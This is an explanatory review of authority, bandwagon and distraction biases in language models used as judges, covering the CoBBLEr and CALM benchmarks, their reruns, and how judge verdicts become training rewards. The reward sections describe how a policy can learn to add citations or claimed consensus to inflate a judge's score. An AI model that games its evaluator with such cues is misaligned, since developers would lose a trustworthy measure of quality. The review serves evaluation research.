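# Authority, bandwagon and distraction effects in AI models used as judges

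## Model judges, cues and what makes a response to a cue a bias

A model judge is a language model that grades the answers of other models. Most researchers call the practice LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. It caught on because a judge needs only a prompt, while other ways of grading open-ended text have drawbacks. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, don't measure coherence or creativity, and human graders are slow and expensive.

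A model judge's verdicts, however, also change with features that are weak evidence of quality. The judge may rate an answer higher or lower because a citation follows it, because a note in the prompt claims that most people prefer it, because of an irrelevant remark, or because it sounds angry. Researchers speak of authority, bandwagon and distraction effects, names mostly borrowed from the study of human judgement. The general term for such a feature is a cue, which is something in the judge's input that can change the verdict without changing the quality of the answer.

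### What a judge reads and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge as a function that takes one or more answers, the criteria, the type of evaluation and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a result, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CALM, a benchmark of twelve judge biases, describes the input more simply as an instruction, a question and the responses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reused CALM's instruction, which is typical of those given to model judges. The judge is told to compare two responses on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore their order, their length and the assistants' names, and to end a short explanation with the letter of the better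 response.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks one. In pointwise judging, it reads a single answer and gives it a score, say from 0 to 9. The two formats can give conflicting results. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet not prefer A when it sees both together. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

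Studies disagree on whether judges resist cues better when they compare two answers or when they score each one separately. Ye and colleagues used pairwise comparison for most of their tests, arguing that context easily sways a lone score when the judge has no reference answer. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that style swayed pairwise comparisons more than scores. They took the answer that a judge had rejected, rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. Averaged over four open models, about 35% of preferences flipped in pairwise comparison, against 9% with scores. A second experiment suggests that this happens because judges comparing two answers tend to pick a winner even when only style separates them. When two answers were designed to follow their instructions equally well, the judges gave them equal scores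 in 85 to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. The judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about judges of 2026.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two ways to use a judge to produce the reward. The judge can label which of two answers is better, and developers then train a separate reward model on the labels. Or the judge can supply the reward directly while the policy trains.

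Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, took the direct route, and their set-up shows the mechanics. The policy writes eight answers to the same prompt. The judge scores each from 0 to 9, and the reward is the expected score

$$s = \sum_x x\,p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to score $x$. A judge split evenly between 6 and 7 thus gives 6.5. The training algorithm then subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from each one and divides by their standard deviation. Answers that come out positive become more probable and the others less so. Pairwise judging can feed the same algorithm, for instance through the share of rival answers that each answer beats, but eight answers make 28 pairs, and Liu and colleagues mainly used scores because comparisons need so much more computation.

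Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small bias toward a cue the same effect as a large one. Suppose all eight answers are equally good, four of them carry a citation, and the judge gives those four 6.2 and the others 6.0. The mean is 6.1 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the answers with a citation get +1 and those without get −1. The result would be the same if the judge had favoured citations by two points instead of 0.2. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) points out more generally that optimisation can amplify even small systematic scoring biases, and this is one way it can happen. A later section looks at the evidence on whether policies pick up such cues.

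Developers train models on such verdicts. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its model series of that name, the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models, which output only a score. For tasks whose results are hard to check, the model being trained acts as the judge, guided by rubrics. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model also grades its own answers, one criterion per call, and the mean of the yes-or-no verdicts is the reward. Anthropic wrote in January 2026, when it published a new constitution for its Claude models, that Claude ranks possible responses and that these rankings can help train its successors.

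### One question, four cues

The examples below use the question "Which is larger, 3.8 or 3.11?" The better answer is 3.8, and the worse answer is 3.11, a common mistake because 11 looks bigger than 8. Ye and colleagues used this pair to illustrate the biases they describe, and Lukassen and colleagues adapted it. Each row adds one cue to the worse answer or to the prompt around it.

| Cue | What the judge sees in addition | Where it sits |
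|---|---|---|
| Authority | After the answer, an invented reference: Patel, R. (2018), *Advanced Algorithms for Computational Mathematics*, p. 143 | In the answer |
| Bandwagon | A note that 90% of people believe the worse answer is better | Outside the answer |
| Distraction | A note that the assistant behind the worse answer loves pasta with homemade tomato sauce | Outside the answer |
| Emotional tone | The same claim in a furious voice, such as "Are you serious? It's 3.11, obviously!" | In the answer |

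In none of the four rows has 3.11 become the larger number.

The last column matters for training because a policy controls only its own answer. It can learn to produce an in-answer cue, such as a reference or a tone, but an outside cue has to come from whoever assembles the judge's prompt. The judge in *SIGMA* receives only the task and the response, so it gets no separate note about what other people prefer. Cues with the same theme can be inside or outside the answer, though. If a policy writes "nine out of ten people agree" in its answer, that bandwagon cue is an in-answer cue.

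Outside cues matter whenever the work under review comes with notes. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports tests of such notes on judges that inspect the work of AI agents. A note asserting that a certain kind of failure was present shifted the verdict far more than a note asking the judge to check for it. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as meaningless text of the same length. So most of the effect in these tests came from the assertion rather than from the extra words.

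A judge can also disregard a cue. Lukassen and colleagues give an example with the question "How far are you from Paris?" The better answer explained that an AI has no physical location, and the worse one said it was not sure of the distance. A note claimed that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the better one and wrote, "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy."

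### Rewarding a cue and punishing it

A judge rewards a cue when the cue raises an answer's score or its chance of winning, and punishes a cue when the cue lowers either. Both are responses to something other than quality, but rewarding a cue leads the judge to overrate answers that carry it, while punishing it leads the judge to underrate them.

Whether a cue can spoil a correct verdict depends on which answer carries it and whether the judge rewards or punishes it. Suppose a judge would correctly pick 3.8 over 3.11 with no cue present. If the judge rewards citations, adding one to 3.11 pulls it towards the wrong answer and may flip the verdict, while adding one to 3.8 only makes the right verdict firmer. If the judge punishes citations, adding one to 3.8 pushes it away from the right answer and may flip the verdict, while adding one to 3.11 only pushes it further from an answer it had already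 rejected.

Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to each answer in turn in 150 pairs, and the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which answer had it. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favor the cited answer. It picked the better answer in 59% of pairs without a citation, 47% with one on the worse answer and 65% with one on the better answer. Five language models from 2026 tended to pick the answer without the citation. Their median accuracy rose from 67% without a citation to 89% when the worse answer had one, and fell to 31%, well below chance, when the better answer did. The 89% doesn't show better judgment, because the verdicts were tracking the citation, and a test that put citations only on worse answers would have greatly overstated these models' accuracy.

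This rule applies to a single choice between two answers, not to training. When the judge's score is used as the reward, a cue that affects the score changes the reward even if it never flips a verdict. A policy that receives a slightly higher reward for including citations in good answers learns to include them, and can then add them to bad answers too.

### When using a cue is a mistake

Researchers have defined the fault in similar ways. For Ye and colleagues, a judge is biased if its verdict changes after a modification that leaves the correctness of the answer alone. Tripathi and colleagues speak of a distractor feature, one that is irrelevant to the criterion the judge has to apply, and of distracted evaluation when adding it changes the assessment. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, state the ideal as cue invariance. With $X$ for the evidence in the texts,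 $C$ for the cues that are not evidence and $r$ for the judge's ranking, it requires

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X).$$

They ask the same of the judge's explanation, which should not drift with the cue either.

These definitions work well for experiments, where the researcher adds the cue on purpose and knows it is not evidence of quality. But they assume that we can tell in advance which features are not evidence. Outside experiments, a citation may well be a sign of a better answer, and a judge that cannot check every claim might be right to rely on it.

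Probability theory gives a test. The weight of a cue as evidence is its likelihood ratio,

$$\frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{good answer})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{bad answer})},$$

and the odds that an answer is good, after one has seen the cue, are the earlier odds times this ratio. Say that 60% of good answers and 30% of bad ones carry citations. The ratio is 2, and a citation moves even odds to 2 to 1, or from a 50% chance to 67%. A missing citation is evidence as well: 40% of good and 70% of bad answers lack one, which moves even odds to 4 to 7, about 36%. If a judge compares one good answer with one bad one, and exactly one of the two has a citation, the odds that it is the good one are $0.6 \times 0.7$ to $0.4 \times 0.3$, or 3.5 to 1 (provided the two answers cite independently). So some extra movement in pairwise judging would be legitimate.

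These figures describe a population of answers, and training changes that population. Once a policy cites a source in every answer, both percentages are 100 and the ratio is 1, so a citation no longer helps the judge tell good answers from bad. A judge that still doubles the odds when it sees a citation is now wrong, even though the same response was sensible earlier. The ratio can also fall below 1. If 5% of good answers and 20% of bad ones contained a reference that looks invented, such a reference would cut the odds that an answer is good to a quarter of their previous value, and the judge would be right to penalize it.

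The test has two conditions. First, the ratio must count only what the cue adds to everything else the judge can see. A citation to Patel (2018) adds nothing for a judge that can compare 3.8 with 3.11 itself, however well citations predict quality on average. Second, "good" means good by the criteria that apply to the task. An insulting tone may be irrelevant to whether a sum is right but a defect in advice to an anxious patient. Similarly, Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the emotional rewrites in their data may also make answers less clear, so part of the judges' response could be fair.

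Under those conditions, a response to a cue is a bias when it moves the verdict further than the likelihood ratio supports, or in the opposite direction. Ignoring an informative cue is also an error, though usually a less serious one. If an experiment adds citations to good and bad answers equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the citations carry no information about quality. A verdict that flips when citations are added shows that the judge uses the cue. Whether this also misleads the judge outside the experiment depends on how informative citations are in the answers it evaluates there.

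### Two hard cases

An answer about a drug's side effects might cite a real trial that reports those side effects. Removing the citation would make the answer worse, because the reader could no longer check it. The citation is therefore part of the answer's quality rather than a cue, and a judge that prefers the cited version makes no mistake. But a judge without access to the source reads much the same text whether or not the trial exists, so it can only apply the average ratio for references that look like this one.

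The citations in Lukassen and colleagues' study were all invented, and some are absurd. One credits Nelson Mandela, in a 1994 interview, with saying that leaving the nest is the last step in a bird's growing up. It seems reasonable for a judge to mark that down. They note that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges of 2026 mark citations down too much. A judge that opens the source largely avoids this problem. If half of good answers but only 5% of bad ones carried a reference that exists and supports the claim, such references would be 10 times as common in good answers, and a policy could not lower that ratio just by adding more references.

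It is harder to say whether a judge is biased when it is swayed by an answer that truthfully reports that nearly all specialists hold a certain view. If specialists agree on true claims more often than on false ones, their consensus is evidence, and a judge that cannot settle the question alone ought to move towards it. But the judge sees only the claim that a consensus exists, and a policy can write that claim just as easily when it is false. The claim therefore remains useful evidence only while false ones are rare or someone checks.

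The same goes for a note outside the answer. In the tests in *Grounded but Not Immune*, a note attributed to a domain expert had the most effect on judges, and one attributed to an earlier model judge had the least. A judge that weighed its sources carefully would also rank them in this order. But the label "expert" was only more text in the prompt, and such notes overturned correct verdicts.

A judge can be wrong to rely on a note even when a real expert wrote it. If a team averages the expert's verdict with the judge's to get two opinions, a judge that follows the note makes the average count the expert twice. Following the note makes the judge's verdict more likely to be right, but the team no longer gets an independent second opinion.

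## How benchmarks measure these biases

In most tests, researchers collect a judge's verdict, add a cue to the prompt, ask again and count how often the verdict changes. The result depends heavily on the details of the test, and some well-known figures come from tests with serious faults.

### CoBBLEr and its random threshold

An early benchmark, CoBBLEr, used a simpler method. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 language models answer the same 50 questions. Each model then judged the answers in pairs, seeing every pair in both orders. The answers were labelled with neutral names such as System Star and System Square. The answers of 15 models make 105 pairs per question, so each judge had 5,250 pairs to compare.

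Koo and colleagues divided six biases into two groups. Implicit biases, which appear with an ordinary prompt, include a preference for answers in a certain position, for longer answers or for the judge's own answers, and a change of verdict when real model names replace neutral ones. Induced biases require an addition to the prompt. They added a fake statistic, "85% believe that System Star is better", to induce a bandwagon effect. They added a remark about what one system likes to eat to distract the judge.

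CoBBLEr counts a judge as influenced whenever it chooses the answer that the note names, without comparing its verdicts before and after the note is added. Koo and colleagues compared the share of such choices with a random threshold of 25%. Guessing would give that share if the judge has to pick the named answer in both orders, since it would do so half of the time in each.

The 25% threshold is based on guessing, which is a poor model of an unbiased judge. If the note names the better answer in half of the pairs, a judge that ignores the note and always recognises the better answer would choose the named answer in both orders 50% of the time, twice the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for a judge that is biased against the named answer. GPT-4 scored 0% with both kinds of note, the best possible result on this scale. But a judge that ignores the notes should choose the named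 answer whenever it is better, so this score suggests that GPT-4 avoided the named answer or often returned no usable verdict.

Most of these 16 models are long out of date. CoBBLEr still matters mainly because later benchmarks reused its cues, and because it also tested human raters, who followed the notes less often than many of the models did.

### CALM and its two rates

CALM, by Ye and colleagues, has twelve tests. Nine change the answers or the prompt around them: position, length, model names, claimed majorities, irrelevant remarks, broken reasoning, citations, emotional tone and notes about an assistant's identity. The other three check whether the verdict changes when the judge reasons step by step, whether the judge favours its own answers, and whether it scores an answer differently when told that a model has refined it.

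The test material comes from three sets of questions. The first has 500 questions in mathematics and science, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer for each. The second has 439 questions from public datasets for preference training, which include a preferred and a rejected answer for each. The third has 500 open-ended questions and is used only in the test of refined answers.

GPT-4-Turbo also produced many of the cues, following a separate instruction for each type, such as to invent a plausible book source for an answer or to give it an angry tone without changing its content. Each change had to leave the answer as correct as before but be large enough to expose a bias. Fixed templates supplied the cues that don't depend on the answer, such as the claimed majorities. Because no step requires a human rater, anyone can repeat the tests on a new judge at little cost.

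For each item, the judge gives one verdict $y_i$ on the original prompt, a second verdict $y'_i$ on the identical prompt, and a verdict $\hat{y}_i$ on the prompt with the cue. Over $n$ items, the robustness rate (RR) and the consistency rate (CR) are

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i], \qquad \mathrm{CR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y'_i = y_i].$$

RR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue appears, and CR is the share that stay the same when nothing changes. In the test of broken reasoning, the flaw makes the originally better answer worse than the other, so the judge should change its verdict and a high RR is a bad sign.

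CR matters because judges are partly random. In CALM, GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when a citation appeared, which sounds as if citations swayed about 15 in 100. But it kept only 85.6% of its verdicts on identical prompts. Nearly all of the apparent effect may have been chance. (The comparison is rough, because Ye and colleagues computed CR over the whole dataset and tested citations on only 150 of its items.)

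### Separating the cue from chance

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's tests on 15 judges. Seven are ordinary language models. Ye and colleagues had also tested two of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The other five are from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The remaining eight judges are typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. Perplexity Decider, for example, is Qwen3.8-27B with a decision component in place of its text output.

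Typed decision models are attractive as judges because a typical language model from 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict. They write neither reasoning nor answers, so CALM's three tests of the judge's own text don't apply to them. Every judge received each of the 13,251 prompts with a cue once and each of the 972 original prompts twice.

Lukassen and colleagues combined the two rates into the excess,

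$$E = \mathrm{CR} - \mathrm{RR},$$

the share of verdicts that the cue changes beyond those that change by chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated 96% of its verdicts on identical prompts and kept 90% when a note claimed that most people preferred the worse answer. Of 100 verdicts, then, 10 changed, but about 4 would have changed anyway. The excess is 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06, or 6 in 100.

The correction can change which judge looks better. When the prompt contained an irrelevant remark about food, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B both had an RR of 0.90. Qwen changed almost as many verdicts without the remark, so its excess was only 1 in 100, while Gemini's was 7 in 100. The effect is larger for typed decision models, most of which almost never change a verdict by chance. The median typed decision model looked more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests by RR, but in only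 three by excess.

Subtracting the two rates is not quite exact, because chance can undo the effect of a cue. With two possible verdicts, a verdict that changes twice is back where it started. Let $q$ be the share of verdicts that the cue changes and $r = 1 - \mathrm{CR}$ the share that chance changes. If the two act independently, the final verdict differs from the original when exactly one of them acts:

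$$1 - \mathrm{RR} = q(1-r) + (1-q)r.$$

Subtracting $r$ gives

$$E = q(1-2r) = q(2\,\mathrm{CR} - 1).$$

Lukassen and colleagues give the example of a cue that changes 20 verdicts in 100 and a judge that changes 10 in 100 by chance. Chance reverses 2 of the 20 and changes 8 of the other 80, so 26 verdicts differ from the original. That is only 16 more than the 10 expected by chance, although the cue changed 20. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the claimed majority, the same formula gives $q = 0.06/0.92$, or about 6.5 in 100, so the difference from the uncorrected 6 in 100 hardly matters.

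Chance and cues probably don't act independently, because both are more likely to change a close decision. This overlap makes the excess even smaller than the formula implies. The excess can therefore understate a cue's effect but not overstate it, as long as chance changes verdicts equally often with and without the cue.

### When a change counts as a bias

When a judge is very consistent, even tiny effects are statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues found a significant excess in 81 of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, leaving aside the test of broken reasoning. They therefore count a judge as biased in a test only if the whole 95% confidence interval of its excess lies above 5 in 100. Only 43 of the 88 combinations met this threshold. Claude Sonnet 5.5 narrowly misses it in the test with a note claiming a majority. Its interval runs from 4 to 9 in 100, so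 the note's effect on its verdicts is significant but doesn't count as a bias.

Any such margin is a judgement call, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge. The median language model of 2026 has a bias in 6 of the 12 tests with a margin of 2 in 100, in 4 with a margin of 5 in 100 and in 3 with a margin of 10 in 100. A margin of 5 in 100 seems reasonable for a judge that ranks models on a leaderboard, but it may be too large for a judge that supplies rewards, because training can amplify even small biases.

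A judge can also miss the threshold because its verdicts are noisy. Solar Decide shows the fewest biases of the eight typed decision models, but it changes about one verdict in ten when given the same preference-data prompt again. Its intervals are so wide that seven of its tests are inconclusive. A result of "no bias found" can therefore mean either that the judge is robust or that the test was too imprecise to settle the question.

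### Controls for the note and for its place

A judge may change its verdict after reading a note because of what the note claims or merely because the prompt contains a note. CALM's identity test adds sentences such as "Assistant A identifies as Black" but has no control for the mere presence of a note. Lukassen and colleagues added a neutral note as a control, which identifies the assistant as a software engineer. For the typed decision models, the median excess in verdict changes was 3 in 100 with the identity notes and 4 in 100 with the neutral one. The small effect therefore comes from adding a note, and the named groups contribute nothing measurable. Compared with the neutral note, a claimed majority multiplied the odds that a typed decision model changed its verdict by 4.7, while the remark about food left the odds about the same.

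Which answer carries the cue matters as much, so Lukassen and colleagues added both citations and padding (extra sentences that repeat what the answer already says) to each answer in turn. CALM pads only the worse answer, and the median 2026 language model then kept 98% of its verdicts. With padding on the better answer, it kept 86%, and median accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. These judges now tend to mark padded answers down, but CALM's version alone would suggest that length no longer affects them.

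RR also doesn't show whether a judge rewards or punishes a cue. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both had an RR of 0.84 when the worse answer carried an invented citation. But GPT-3.5 Turbo chose that answer 12 percentage points more often than it had without the citation, and GPT-4o chose it 13 points less often. Predicting what a policy could learn from these judges requires knowing how much more or less often they choose the cited answer.

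### Scores instead of choices

CoBBLEr and the rerun of CALM use only pairwise judging. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, which range from school mathematics to medical research and social stereotypes, and used answers from six models. For each of seven cues, they made a positive and a negative version of every answer. For example, they suggested prestige by putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before the answer. For the bandwagon cue, they added a note at the end saying that most reviewers had found the answer helpful or unhelpful.

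Seven judges scored the 4,500 original answers and 63,000 altered ones. The study appeared in July 2026, but its judges, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024 and 2025.

| Study | Judges | Questions | What the judge returns | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | 16 | 50 | A choice between two answers | Share of biased choices, against random choice |
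| Ye and colleagues | 6 | 1,439 | Mostly a choice between two answers | RR, with CR for comparison |
| Lukassen and colleagues | 15 | 972 | A choice, or a probability for each answer | Excess |
| Xu and colleagues | 7 | 4,500 | A score from 1 to 10 | Change in the mean score |

The sign of a change in the mean score shows whether a cue raises or lowers judges' scores. Random variation also tends to cancel out in a mean, whereas it increases a count of changed verdicts.

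A ceiling effect could distort the results. With an ordinary prompt, the original answers scored about 8.5 on average, which left little room for positive cues to raise them. Xu and colleagues therefore used a stricter prompt that lowered the average to about 5.5. Negative cues still had the larger effect, lowering scores by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for the other judges, while positive cues raised them by 0.02 to 0.24.

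The figures for positive cues are too high because they average only the five cues whose positive versions raised scores. The other two, praise from reviewers and a favourable description of the author's social group, lowered scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results for individual benchmarks average +0.23 over the five cues but only +0.07 over all seven.

The reaction to reviewers' praise also shows a gap in the rerun of CALM. Lukassen and colleagues always told the judge that a majority preferred the worse answer, assuming that such a claim can only help the answer it names. A judge that distrusts popular answers would easily pass that test.

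Averaging scores across benchmarks can also hide effects, because increases and decreases cancel out. An inserted citation raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 0.21 on a set of medical questions and lowered them by 0.16 on a set about social reasoning, but the average change over all nine benchmarks was 0.02.

### Does comparing answers amplify a bias?

Ye and colleagues expected cues to affect comparisons less than scores, while Tripathi and colleagues found that they affected comparisons more. The two 2026 studies can't resolve this disagreement because one used only comparisons and the other only scores, with different judges and cues. A claimed majority also means something different in each format, since it ranks one answer above the other in a comparison but can only praise or criticize an answer judged alone.

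Still, there is good reason to expect comparisons to amplify a cue when two answers are close, because they turn a slight preference into an all-or-nothing verdict that a small influence can reverse. The probabilities from typed decision models fit this explanation. In most of the tests, 30% of verdicts flipped when the judge had originally given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. The exceptions were an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer, which flipped even confident verdicts. Ye and colleagues also found more bias on the preference data than on mathematics and science, and suspected that this was because the answers in the preference data were closer in quality.

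When one answer is clearly better, a comparison instead hides the cue's effect. In tests with citations, claimed majorities, emotional tone and a change of order, the median typed decision model moved its probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts. Its verdict flipped about as often.

A flip rate depends on the pairs in the test as well as the judge. An RR of 0.90 on pairs that differ widely in quality suggests a much stronger bias than the same RR on pairs of nearly equal quality.

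### Faults in the test material

In the data that Ye and colleagues released, the better answer always comes first, and they don't mention shuffling. If the judges saw the pairs in that order, a judge that always picked the first answer would have been 100% accurate. A preference for the first answer would also have made the judge harder to sway with a cue on the second. This is a realistic concern for judges from 2024, because GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer 36 to 42 percentage points less often when Lukassen and colleagues moved it from first to second place. They therefore showed the better answer first in only half of the items.

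GPT-4-Turbo invented a source for each answer in CALM, but most citations in the released file appear to belong to other questions. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that someone mixed them up after GPT-4-Turbo wrote them. If the experiments used the same file, the authority results partly measure how judges respond to a reference on the wrong subject, which even a judge that gives sources a lot of weight could reasonably mark down. For the rerun, Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write new citations to match the answers they were added to.

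The rewrites for emotional tone use the mathematics and science pairs, for which GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to write two correct and complete answers, one less clear and coherent than the other. In one pair, both answers reach the same price for a pen, but the better one works it out in plain sentences and the worse one ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude". The first answer is better only in presentation, and rewriting it in an angry tone may remove that advantage. If a judge then prefers the slangy answer, it disagrees with the original label but has not clearly made a mistake.

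When answers are rewritten in an emotional tone, the prompt accounts for 90% of the variation in whether a language model changes its verdict. Some rewrites change almost no judge's verdict, while others change nearly every judge's. Lukassen and colleagues point out that either those items are hard for any model or their rewrites change more than the tone, and that human ratings of the same items would be needed to tell which. Xu and colleagues collected human ratings for their own rewrites of length and tone, and found that the rated quality stayed the same. But their positive version of tone only adds a few neutral, scholarly words, so this result is weak evidence that angry or fearful rewrites also preserve quality.

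The two CALM studies show how much such choices can matter. Both tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its RR rose from 0.79 in the original study to 0.92 in the rerun with a claimed majority, and from 0.79 to 0.90 with the remark about food. Greater consistency explains only a small part of this, since CR on the preference data rose from 0.925 to 0.954. In the rerun, Lukassen and colleagues also shuffled the answers, made the model's output less random and used more items for the claimed majorities. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, so comparing RRs from different studies is risky, even for the same model. Conclusions about how judges have changed since 2024 are safer when old and new models answer the same prompts, as they did in the rerun.

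### Biases outside the list

All of these studies test cues that researchers chose in advance, so a judge could pass every test and still respond to a feature nobody thought to include. BiasScope addresses this by automating the discovery of new biases.

A worked example or a clearer structure can also change a verdict, and often should, so someone still has to check whether the features an automated search returns are cues.

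## Fabricated citations and references in an answer

A citation cue is a reference that appears to support an answer without improving it, unlike a real source, which backs the claim and lets the reader check it. A citation also differs from an expert endorsement, covered in a later section, because it points to a document the judge could in principle open rather than to a person's approval of the answer. Most judges in bias tests can't open documents, though, and see only the text of the reference.

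CALM, the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, uses three forms of citation. For each, GPT-4-Turbo fills in a template with an invented source that fits the answer. The examples below come from the rerun by Lukassen and colleagues, who added each citation in brackets after "The bird leaves its nest," the answer to a puzzle about the stages of a bird's life.

| Form | What GPT-4-Turbo invents | Example |
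|---|---|---|
| Book | Author, year, title and page | Barnett, J. (2017), *The Journey of Avian Life*, p. 142 |
| URL | An address made of keywords | A page on an ornithology site, with "nesting-process" and "nest-leaving" in its address |
| Quotation | A remark by a famous politician or scientist | Nelson Mandela in a 1994 interview, on leaving the nest as an image of independence |

The quotation is close to an endorsement, because a famous person appears to give the answer. In this example it is also the longest citation and starts by repeating the answer word for word.

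### How the judges of 2024 reacted

Ye and colleagues tested six judges, which kept between 66% (ChatGPT) and 87% (Claude 3.5) of their verdicts when an answer included a fabricated citation. Citations in the form of URLs changed the fewest verdicts for every judge, perhaps because URLs are short and models often encounter them.

Some of these changes were due to chance. Subtracting each judge's RR from its CR on the preference data gives the rate of changes beyond chance, which was 24 in 100 for ChatGPT, 12 to 14 for GPT-4o and Qwen2, 9 for GLM-4, 5 for Claude 3.5 and 1 for GPT-4-Turbo.

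Ye and colleagues concluded that judges trust citations. In their case studies, the judge "openly favored answers containing citations, even when these were fake". The RRs can't confirm this because they don't show the direction of a change. In the rerun, the same version of GPT-4o marked down answers with citations, so it may already have penalized them in 2024. However, the mismatched references in CALM's released data make it hard to know what the judges were reacting to then.

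### The reversal in 2026

Of the 15 judges in the rerun, only GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model CALM calls ChatGPT) still rewarded citations. The five language models from 2026 chose the worse answer 14 to 36 percentage points less often when it contained an invented citation, and the better answer 32 to 39 points less often when it contained one.

The table shows how often each answer won, with and without a citation. The figures are calculated from the accuracies that Lukassen and colleagues report, so rounding can shift a difference by a point.

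| Judge | Worse answer wins: without → with citation | Better answer wins: without → with citation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% → 53% | 59% → 65% |
| GPT-4o | 38% → 25% | 62% → 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41% → 6% | 59% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% → 10% | 71% → 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% → 13% | 74% → 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% → 11% | 67% → 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33% → 12% | 67% → 31% |

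These losses explain why the five newer models' median accuracy changed from 67% without a citation to either 89% or 31% with one.

An invented citation reduced the better answer's wins by 51 to 55%, depending on which of the five models judged it, and the worse answer's wins by between 50% (Gemini) and 85% (GPT-6.1 Sol). The drop in percentage points was larger for the better answer because it had more wins to lose.

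All eight typed decision models also chose the cited answer less often, though for Clef Flash the drop was slight when the citation was on the better answer. Adding the citation to the better answer lowered its share by 38 points with Perplexity Decider and 34 with Clef, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, and by 38 with Qwen itself. Neither Perplexity Decider nor Clef writes an explanation, so a judge evidently doesn't have to reason about a source in writing to mark down the answer that cites it.

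The ranking of the three citation forms has changed less than the direction of the effect. When a fabricated citation was added to the better answer, the median language model in 2026 kept 69% of its verdicts for URLs, 60% for books and 59% for quotations. URLs were also the least disruptive form in 2024, when Ye and colleagues interpreted the results as a sign of trust.

Lukassen and colleagues can't say what caused the reversal because the models' training data are not public. One possible explanation is that newer models have learned how often machine-written references are false.

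### Scores for single answers

The evidence on how fabricated citations affect scores comes from the older judges that Xu and colleagues tested. In the positive version of their citation cue, a language model inserted an academic-looking reference into the answer. For example, an answer stating that moss and trees are typical of a forest then included "(Allen, 2011)" and a matching entry at the end.

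The negative version marks the claims with "[citation needed]" and ends with a note that no cited source supports them. The original answer has no references either, so the negative version measures how the judge responds to an explicit complaint about missing sources, rather than to their absence.

Xu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge, gave average scores of 5.84 out of 10 to the original answers, 5.86 to those with an invented reference and 5.05 to those with the complaint.

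The complaint lowered scores on all nine benchmarks, but much more on some than on others. Scores fell by 0.98 to 1.25 points on the five that cover medical research, graduate-level science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and social stereotypes. They fell by only 0.32 to 0.46 points on the four that cover school mathematics, common sense, school science and social reasoning.

Xu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the judge treating the cue as a sign of factual reliability, which matters most on questions of knowledge. This makes sense, since a reader can check a sum by redoing it but has to take a claim about a medical trial on trust. However, two benchmarks don't fit this explanation. The drop was 1.05 points on social stereotypes, although those questions hardly depend on specialist knowledge, and only 0.46 on school science.

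To test whether the cue really lowers quality, Xu and colleagues had three graduate students compare 250 answers with their altered versions. The average ratings were between 2.96 and 3.04 on a scale where 3 means equally good. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge overreacts to the cue.

The comparison favours the students, though, because they saw both versions together and could tell that the answer was the same, while the judge scored each version alone. The prompt templates that Xu and colleagues print also have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judges saw only what was in those templates, they had little besides the complaint to base their scores on.

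### True and false claims with citations

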